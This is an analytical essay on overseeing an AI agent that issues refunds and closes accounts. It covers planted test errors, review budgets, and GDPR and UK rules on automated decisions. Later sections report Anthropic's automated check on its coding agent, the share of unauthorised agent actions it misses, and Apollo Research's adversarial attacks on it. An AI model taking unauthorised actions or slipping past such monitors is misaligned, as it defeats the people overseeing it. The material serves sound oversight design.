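A planted error can be too easy to catch because it looks fake or because the error itself is obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 threat image projection (TIP) images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a gun lying on a small purse, where a terrorist would not put it.

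Obvious errors affected the detection rate more than fake-looking ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the same images to 83 other screeners and estimated that giveaway flaws raised the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out uncluttered bags, where a threat is easy to see, lowered the rate by about ten points.

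The retailer's best source of planted errors is its own past mistakes, with the names, dates and order numbers changed. If it uses only errors that reviewers caught, the planted errors will be easier to catch than average, so it should also include errors that were first found through complaints or a second review. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends a large collection that represents the threats screeners have to find.

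Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a refund file that lacks the customer's earlier claim. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Omissions also occur in practice. Naito cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models in which 3.45% contained omissions and 1.47% contained invented statements.

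Planted errors alone can't measure false alarms, so *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also gives AI reviewers 15 clean papers along with 45 copies with planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses 90 planted mistakes to measure an AI checker's catch rate, and has people check 316 mistakes the checker reported in published papers to see how many were real. Checking reported mistakes this way suits the retailer, because a second person already confirms each flag.

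### Inserting, revealing and removing them

A planted refund that pays out real money is simply another error. The retailer could handle plants as follows.

1. Create an invented customer, order and delivery history that agree with each other except for the planted error.
2. Mark the item in a field that reviewers can't see, and have the payment system reject anything with that mark, whatever the reviewer decides.
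3. Insert plants at random times through the same queue as real refunds, and vary the number from day to day.
4. As soon as the reviewer answers, reveal the plant and show the record that contained the error.
5. Exclude plants from estimates of the error rate, from the rules that raise or lower the sampling rate, and from any data used to retrain the agent.
6. Each evening, compare the list of inserted plants with the list of removed ones, and find any that are missing.

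If the retailer instead adds an error to a real refund, as TIP does with real bags, someone must review the original refund afterwards. An airport screener who finds a projected gun has to examine the bag again with the image removed.

Revealing which cases are planted tests also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only through threat image projection (TIP), which plants fake threats in X-ray images, may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted threat. When a reviewer flags a real refund, the software should therefore show a message that a colleague will check it, rather than a message that it wasn't a test.

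Plants also become less useful once reviewers recognise them. The airport had about 1,000 threat images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. At 50 plants a week, a reviewer at the retailer would see 1,000 in 20 weeks, so the retailer needs a steady supply of new ones.

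### Whether plants make reviewers better

Planting 250 errors a week would raise the share of wrong items in the retailer's queue from 0.7% to about 6%. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, this might improve the catch rate as well as measure it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which students searched for letters. In the first, a tenth of 250 displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, and revealing each one after the student answered, helped students find more of the rare targets in the original 250. Scattering the additions worked about as well as inserting a block of 50 displays in which half had a target.

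In the second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. The more often a letter appeared among the plants, the more students improved at detecting it. When all the plants were one letter, students did not improve at detecting the other. Eye-tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they saw most often in the plants, which may explain this. They did not inspect more of each display.

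The fourth experiment compared plants with and without feedback. Students found 68.7% of the real targets without plants and 74.4% with them. For the letter that made up 80% of the plants, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically reliable. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback because the group that received it found more targets overall. That is weak evidence, because the group's advantage was not reliably larger with plants than without them, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

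Other attempts to make targets seem more common have had less welcome side effects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Volunteers searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target. The search was interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and volunteers got feedback on every answer in these bursts. They missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more false alarms.

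Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, changed what people believed about their performance. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, regardless of their real results. They then missed fewer cancers than people without feedback, but raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, volunteers read that they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms. They raised more false alarms and did not reliably miss fewer cancers.

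Chen and Howe asked whether searching images with planted targets is a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. With realistic imitation tumours, people who saw planted targets probably found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

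| Experiment | Compared with | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: planted letters | No plants | More | No change, under 2% |
| Wolfe and colleagues: bursts of frequent targets | Rare targets without bursts | More | More |
| Kunar and colleagues: false feedback on misses | No feedback | More | More |
| Kunar and colleagues: false feedback on both errors | No feedback | No reliable change | More |
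| Chen and Howe: one reader with plants | Two readers and a third to settle disagreements | Probably more | Almost three times as many |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Caruso and colleagues explain that bursts and false feedback both lead people to expect more targets, which lowers their decision threshold. A lower threshold produces few false alarms when a T is easy to tell from an L, but many when a tumour looks like the tissue around it. Chen and Howe also used a harder test, comparing planted targets with a second reader instead of with nothing. But their experiments had only 13 or 14 initial observers per arrangement, so they could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

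Even with more false alarms, planted errors could pay off for the retailer, because a missed error costs it far more than a false alarm. Suppose the planted errors raised its reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 76% only by lowering their threshold for flagging an item. Their false-alarm rate would then rise from 1% to 1.6%, according to the signal detection formulas. Across 890 items a day, the extra errors caught would save about $90, and the extra false alarms would cost about $27 at $5 each.

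### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Plants reveal how reviewers handle errors that somebody thought to plant. To learn about real ones, the retailer can have two people review the same items independently. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 20 errors are 80% of the total, the total is about 25. The two lists together contain 23 different errors, which leaves about two that neither reviewer found. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anything from 23 to 28. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second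 catch.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first one missed as an error the first one found. This assumption fails when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 50 errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of the 30 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones. Each finds 31 on average, about 25 of them in common, so the formula gives a total of about 38. Together the reviewers have found about 37, so they would think they had missed one or two errors, when they had missed about 13.

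Errors of this kind do occur. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish misses caused by bad luck from those caused by the target or the scene, which a searcher would probably repeat if shown the same display again. The seven omissions in Litvak's test are another example, because no comparison of the AI systems' lists would have revealed them. The retailer should treat the estimated total as a minimum and plant some of these hard errors to see whether anyone catches them.

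Double review also needs enough real errors. The retailer closes 500 accounts every two and a half days, 25 of them in error, and reviewing all 500 a second time takes 2,000 minutes. To collect 25 errors among small refunds, two people would each have to review 5,000 refunds, which would occupy the whole team for 11 days. Double review is therefore practical for closures, but planted errors are the better measure for small refunds.

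### Indirect signs

Review logs can give a warning sooner than either method. The simplest check compares review time with the length of the item. A file with ten records should take longer than a file with two, so the retailer can fit

review time = a + b × number of records

for each reviewer. If b is close to zero, that reviewer is probably not reading the longer files.

The number of records a reviewer opens is another early warning. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in another model's drafts and could look up the original statements one line at a time. In almost every review, it looked up either everything or nothing. In one test, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up such a line. The result doesn't apply directly to people, who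 can also misread a record.

A longer review isn't necessarily a better one. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people given planted targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image held no target, while people without them took 13.5. In the second, both groups took about 15 seconds, although the group given planted targets probably found more targets.

The catch rate at different points in a session is a more direct sign, and the retailer can measure it with planted errors. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes an airport study based on threat image projection (TIP) in which detection under a high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their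 performance changes over a session. If the retailer divides each session into thirds, a month of planted errors will be enough to measure the catch rate in each third to within about five percentage points.

Reversals on appeal can reveal errors that earlier checks missed. Naito describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated. For each refusal that it reverses, the retailer should look up whether a reviewer had approved it. Any that a reviewer approved are certain misses and make excellent plants. But customers don't appeal refunds they should never have received, so reversals can't measure the catch rate for overpayments.

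### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest one to check first.

| Design choice | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Reviewers catch fewer plants late in a batch | The batch is too long | Shorten it and add breaks |
| Batching | Many appeals succeed against one bulk approval or standing rule | The group contained items that needed different decisions | Pause the rule, reopen everything it settled, and remove exceptions earlier |
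| Sampling | The sample contains no reported errors, but reviewers also miss most plants | The catch rate is low, whatever the error rate | Improve the review before reducing the sample |
| Sampling | Complaints reveal a kind of error that reviewers never report | The risk score gives those items a low rank | Enlarge the random sample and plant that kind of error |
| Routing | Items wait longer, but reviews take as long as before | The owner is overloaded or away | Limit the load and send the excess to a deputy |
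| Routing | An owner flags far fewer items than other reviewers do in a random selection | The owner gains from approval or can't really refuse | Change the owner or give them the authority |
| Timeouts | More requests expire | Requests arrive almost as fast as reviewers can answer | Send fewer requests or add reviewers |
| Timeouts | Requests fall suddenly while the agent is as busy as ever | People have found a way around the hold | Provide an official urgent route and log its use |
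| Any | Reviewers catch most plants, but appeals reveal many misses | The plants are too easy or recognisable | Replace them with errors that reviewers missed |
| Any | Long files take no more time than short ones | Reviewers aren't opening the records | Put the decisive record on the first screen |

### Objections to planting errors

Plants take time away from real work. At two minutes each, 250 plants use 500 of the 9,000 minutes that the retailer's reviewers have in a five-day week. If the catch rate stayed at 70%, the reviewers would catch 20 real errors a week instead of 21, a loss of about $300. The catch rate would have to rise to 74% to make up for the loss.

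Heavier planting is harder to justify as a way to catch more errors. In the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, plants made up a quarter of the displays. If the students had spent that time on real displays instead, they would have found about 23% more real targets, even at the lower detection rate they had without plants. The retailer should plant errors mainly to measure the catch rate and treat any improvement as a bonus. Once the rate is stable, 100 plants a week would still be enough to measure it to within nine percentage points.

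Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them, but the plants don't have to be secret. Chen and Howe told their participants about the plants, reasoning that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and the participants still became more willing to report a target. The airport's screeners also knew about TIP, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said it made the job more engaging.

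The complaint is fairer when managers punish people on little evidence. A reviewer who misses 20 of 50 planted errors in a week may have had bad luck, so the retailer should wait for results on at least 200 before requiring anyone to retrain. It should also report results truthfully. In Kunar and colleagues' first experiment, people who read that they were doing badly reported the least motivation. In another, with only 20 people in each group, volunteers who read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral text, with no reliable increase in false alarms. The retailer could honestly explain what a wrong account closure does to a customer at almost no cost.

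The most serious objection is that reviewers may learn to spot only planted errors. Airport screeners don't seem to do this by looking for flaws in the images, because they detected 88% of the plants even though only about one image in six had the kind of flaw that made a threat easier to find. Reviewers are more likely to learn to look only for the kinds of error that are planted, since students in Becker and colleagues' second experiment got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the plants. They didn't get reliably worse at it either. The retailer can reduce this risk by planting many kinds of error and adding new kinds as they are discovered. To catch undiscovered kinds, it still needs complaints and a careful second review of randomly chosen refunds that reviewers approved.

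## Dividing a limited review budget

The retailer's five reviewers have a total of 1,800 minutes a day to review held account closures, sampled refunds and planted errors. The retailer can divide this time in four steps.

1. Sort the agent's decisions into classes by how often they are wrong, how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it.
2. Pick out the classes in which the law requires a person to consider every decision.
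3. Give each class a rule that sets how many decisions to review, how to group them, who reviews them and what happens if nobody answers.
4. Test all the rules together.

### Sorting by error rate, harm and reversibility

The number of errors in a class is a poor guide to where reviewers should spend their time. Two thirds of the agent's errors are in small refunds, where a minute of review saves the least money. A better measure is

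loss avoided per minute = p × h × r × loss per error / minutes per item

where p is the error rate, h is the catch rate and r is the share of the loss that a review can still prevent. If the action waits for the reviewer, or the retailer can fully reverse it later, r is 1. With r at 1 and a catch rate of 0.7, a minute of review saves $17.50 on account closures, $2.10 on larger refunds and $0.05 on small ones.

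Whether to review an action before or after it happens depends mainly on how easily it can be reversed. If reopening a wrongly closed account recovered only a tenth of the loss, reviewing closures afterwards would save $1.75 per minute of review, compared with $17.50 for reviewing them beforehand. Holding small refunds for review would gain almost nothing, since the retailer can correct most of them later.

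Anthropic sorts its coding agent's actions in a similar way, as it explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead unchecked, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to an automated check.

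People may disagree about what is harmful, so the retailer should write down its criteria before sorting. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model simulated three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled 125 actions by a coding agent. It labelled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

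A class can also be too broad. Suppose 100 of the 1,800 larger refunds each day exceed $1,000, and an error in one costs $1,500 on average. At the same 2% error rate, reviewing these 100 refunds saves $10.50 a minute, compared with about $1.60 for the rest. If the retailer has 540 minutes for larger refunds, it can save about $2,650 by checking all 100 first and using the remaining time to sample the others, compared with about $1,130 by sampling the whole class at random.

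### Decisions that a person has to consider

For some decisions, the law limits what a company can leave to software, even when a review would save little. Whether reviewing only a sample of these decisions is enough depends on the law.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. European regulators read the article as prohibiting such decisions and require any human involvement to be more than token.

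Reviewing a sample of decisions isn't enough to satisfy Article 22. If a company reviews 1% of its significant decisions, the other 99% are still fully automated. For those, it needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must also let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so it needs reviewers for the cases people bring to it as well as any it samples.

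In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber has stopped the violations but appealed the fine. (The EDPB is the board of EU data protection authorities.)

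Temporary suspensions were among the violations, so a step can be unlawful even if the company can reverse it. If the retailer's agent freezes a shopper's account for an hour, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. Freezing the account of someone who sells through the site for a living could have a significant effect.

The UK changed its version of the GDPR in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Companies may make most significant decisions this way if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act sets stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

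The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rejects spot checks as meaningful human involvement because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample. The reviewer must also have the authority to change the decision and must consider it before the company applies it. A sample taken afterwards doesn't qualify, because it leaves out some decisions and reviews the others too late, but the company can still use one to measure quality. The guidance may change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as under consultation, and in November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

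Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves more room for sampling because it is about overseeing a system. In Naito's summary, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation and to detect and address anomalies. A random sample can help them do this if they have the power to act on what they find. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

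High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but probably not refunds. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and a company that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act by reviewing only a sample of decisions could still breach Article 22.

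Reviewing every decision isn't enough if the reviewers have no time or real power. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets no minimum time per case but warns that review becomes less meaningful as the time shrinks. It also describes a Polish employment service whose handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely went against the algorithm. The Dutch authority had developed guidelines on the subject by July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

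These rules also limit batching and timeouts. A reviewer who approves 200 significant decisions with one "yes" is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved in any of them. If a significant action goes ahead because nobody answered in time, no person has considered it. Refusing by default can cause the same problem. It keeps a customer's account open when the review of a proposed closure times out, but for a loan application it could amount to an automatic refusal of credit.

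The retailer should therefore have a person consider every closure, where review also saves the most money. Most refund decisions are unlikely to be legally significant, but a refused $300 refund could matter a great deal to someone with little money. The ICO advises companies that can't reliably identify such people to apply the safeguards to everyone. The retailer can do this by letting any customer ask a person to reconsider a refusal.

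### When more review lets more errors through

Once closures are covered, sending as many refunds as possible to the same reviewers out of caution can backfire. In Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, when the automated guard sends too many harmless actions, the simulated reviewer tires before the dangerous ones arrive.

The simulated reviewer judges a set number of actions perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. Turan tried three values for that number.

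| Actions judged perfectly | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this pattern of tiring rather than measuring it in people. The best shares of 64% to 72% also depend on the test set. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or a block, so a guard that sent about two thirds of them for review could in principle have sent mostly dangerous ones. In a class where 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the best share would probably be far lower. Turan also limits the argument to subjective judgements whose outcomes come late. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan recommends measuring the person and the software against it and using the better one.

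The retailer can apply the same reasoning without assuming a fatigue curve. Reviewers spend 800 minutes on 200 closures, which carry $20,000 of possible losses, and a 70% catch rate saves $14,000. Suppose a manager adds 200 larger refunds to their queue but gives them no extra time. The refunds add only $1,200 of possible losses. If the catch rate for the whole queue falls below 66%, the retailer saves less than before, even though its reviewers check twice as many decisions.

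### A day's plan for the retailer

The retailer could give its three classes these rules.

| | Small refunds | Larger refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | After the refund | After the refund | Before the closure |
| Share reviewed | Random 1% | Random 15% | All |
| Grouping | By reason, 15 to 30 at a time | By reason, 15 to 30 at a time | Decided one at a time |
| Reviewer | Anyone available | Anyone available | Owner of the region, then a deputy |
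| If nobody answers | The refund stands | The refund stands | The account stays open |

The reviews take 1,700 minutes, and the remaining 100 go to 50 planted refund errors. The next table compares this plan with a random sample from the whole day's output, at the catch rate assumed so far and at 0.14, which is close to the result of Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. The comparison assumes the retailer can fully reverse any refund error its reviewers catch.

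| | Minutes | Errors caught, h = 0.7 | Loss avoided, h = 0.7 | Errors caught, h = 0.14 | Loss avoided, h = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 closures | 800 | 7.0 | $14,000 | 1.4 | $2,800 |
| 270 larger refunds | 540 | 3.8 | $1,134 | 0.8 | $227 |
| 180 small refunds | 360 | 0.6 | $19 | 0.1 | $4 |
| 50 planted errors | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole plan | 1,800 | 11.4 | $15,153 | 2.3 | $3,031 |
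| Random sample of everything | 1,800 | 4.2 | $1,045 | 0.8 | $209 |

At a catch rate of 0.7, the plan catches about 11 of the day's 136 errors but avoids about $15,150 of the $33,500 in losses, compared with about $1,050 for the random sample. Nearly all of the difference comes from closures.

At a catch rate of 14%, the plan still avoids over 14 times as much loss as the random sample, but only 9% of the total. Hiring would not help much. Five more reviewers working only on larger refunds would avoid another $756 a day at that catch rate, while raising the first five reviewers' catch rate from 14% to 18% would avoid about $870.

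The plan accepts higher losses on an average day in order to check whether reviewers still catch errors and whether small refunds have gone wrong. If the retailer dropped the planted errors and the sample of small refunds, it could spend those 460 minutes on larger refunds and avoid about $950 more in losses a day. But a faulty update that raised the error rate for small refunds to 3% would cost another $13,500 a day, so noticing it one day sooner would cover the cost of two weeks of these checks.

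If second reviews of closures work as well as hoped, moving the 540 minutes from larger refunds to these reviews would save about $2,800 instead of $1,134. But the retailer would then learn nothing about errors in larger refunds, so it should try the change before making it permanent.

The plan also leaves out the time a second person needs to confirm each reported error. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct decisions, they flag about 18 decisions a day, which take 53 minutes to recheck. The retailer could free that time by reviewing 27 fewer of the larger refunds, at a cost of about $110.

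Planted closures may be worth more than planted refunds, because one percentage point of catch rate is worth $200 a day on closures and $16 on the sampled larger refunds. Reviewers could answer 25 planted closures in the same 100 minutes, and adding them would also raise the share of wrong items in the closure queue from 5% to about 16%.

### How the four choices affect one another

Routing closures by owner makes them harder to batch by kind. Suppose closures fall equally into five kinds, such as suspected fraud and long inactivity. The day's 200 closures include 40 of each kind, enough for a batch of 30. Once the software divides them among four owners, each owner gets only ten of each kind. At this rate an owner would need nine working hours to collect 15 of one kind, far longer than the one-hour limit on a hold. The owner should therefore review closures as they arrive, while the software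 batches refunds, which can wait.

The plan uses every minute of the day, and a queue of held items grows very long when reviewers have no spare time. The four owners must therefore review closures, which are held, before anything else. Closures take up 800 of the owners' combined 1,440 minutes, or 56%. The owners can review larger refunds and planted ones between closures. The fifth reviewer has exactly enough time for the small refunds.

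If closures take longer than expected, reviewers should postpone the sampled refunds rather than skip them. The agent may make different mistakes on busy days, such as sale days, and a sample that leaves out those days will give a misleading error rate. If postponed refunds pile up for several days, the retailer should lower the sampling rate for later days and record the change.

Filtering changes the error rate in every queue that follows it. Suppose the retailer scores larger refunds for risk, and the top 15% contain 45% of the errors. Reviewers who check that 15% will find errors in 6% of them instead of 2%, and catch three times as many errors in the same 540 minutes. Among the other 1,530 refunds, the error rate falls to 1.3%. The retailer should still mix a random sample of these into the same queue. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise suggests adding random cases to those an algorithm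 selects, so that reviewers can't blindly trust the selection.

### Letting software check first

The retailer could also have a second program check the agent's decisions before people do. In Anthropic's check for its coding agent, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

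| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the unauthorised actions through. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher than the measured rate, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Anthropic could not include actions that nobody noticed.

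Nobody has tested this check on refunds, but the figures can illustrate how to combine software with people. The table applies these figures to the 1,800 larger refunds, with a catch rate of 0.7 for human reviewers.

| | Refunds people review | Minutes | Errors stopped | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review a random 15% | 270 | 540 | 3.8 | $1,130 |
| People review what the fast filter flags | 184 | 367 | 23.5 | $7,060 |
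| Software blocks after both stages, with no reviewer | 0 | 0 | 29.9 | $8,960 |

The fully automated version stops the most errors but blocks about seven valid refunds a day. If reviewers could overturn the blocks, they would see 37 refunds, of which about 30 were wrong. At a catch rate of 0.7, they would approve nine of the wrong ones, at a cost of $2,690, to recover the seven valid ones. Reviewers would probably do better than 0.7 in a queue where most items are wrong. Even so, the retailer should measure how well they judge blocked refunds before letting them overturn blocks.

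A first check also makes the remaining errors rarer. If it stopped 83% of wrong closures, fewer than two would be left among the roughly 190 closures that passed, an error rate of 0.9%. Reviewing the closures that passed would save about $3 a minute instead of $17.50, and the low-prevalence effect would probably reduce that further, so the retailer would have to recalculate the whole plan. It should still have people review every closure, because a wrong one is costly and hard to reverse. Anthropic likewise warns that its check can't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

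The check also needs limits. Anthropic stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the software ends the session, which is a form of holding by default. Naito objects more generally that somebody must still verify an unreliable program that checks another program. The retailer therefore needs to sample the refunds that its software passed and plant errors that the software should block.

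Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, a first check that permanently removes 95% of it would delay an overload by 11.4 years, far longer than doubling the number of reviewers would.

### What the flagged sessions can and can't tell us

The automated check also seems to do better in Anthropic's figures from flagged coding sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database, and the gap persisted at every severity level it tested. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data.

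Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow this advice will do more of their riskiest work under manual approval. Mistakes in that work are more likely to cause serious damage, so the manual sessions could look worse even if people were just as good as the software at stopping dangerous actions.

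Using flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of them, along with 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless automated ones. Sessions with serious harm would then make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated ones, even though both modes had the same number. This could happen if blocked attempts caused the safety systems to flag more automated sessions in which no harm occurred. We can't tell whether it did, since Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share its systems flagged.

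The figures therefore add little to the evidence from the experiment with planted commands, in which software and people judged the same commands. They do make it less likely that the check works well only in tests, because a check that failed badly in real use would probably have produced a worse result than 2.4%.

The retailer could compare people and the automated check more fairly by assigning refunds to one or the other at random. It would need about 160 known errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 83%, and the practical way to get that many is to plant them.

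### Testing the whole plan

Before launch, the retailer should run the plan on a past month of decisions whose outcomes it knows. This will reveal classes that are too broad, owners who would have had too much work and holds that would have expired overnight. After launch, it should change one rule at a time where it can, so it can tell which change caused an effect.

Testing each part separately isn't enough. A reviewer may correctly refuse a closure that the software then carries out anyway. The retailer should send a few planted errors through the entire process, using invented accounts, and check that the hold worked, the right owner received the request and the account stayed open. For sampled refunds, the share of errors that the retailer puts right is

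share put right = s × h × r

where s is the sampling rate. If the retailer samples 15% of larger refunds, catches 70% of the errors in the sample and recovers 90% of the money, it puts right 9.5% of the loss in that class.

An automated check needs tests that its developers can't prepare for. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples and gave Anthropic some of the ones that got past it. Anthropic used them to strengthen the check, and Apollo then tested it again, including on examples it had kept secret. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retailer should likewise hide some planted errors from whoever adjusts its software.

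The first week should show whether the plan is working roughly as calculated. At a catch rate of 0.7, reviewers will confirm about 57 real errors in five days, and at 0.14 about 11. If they confirm only 11 but catch most of the planted errors, either the agent makes fewer mistakes than the retailer thought or the planted errors are too easy to spot. If they miss most of the planted errors too, the retailer should find out why before it reduces any class's share of review.
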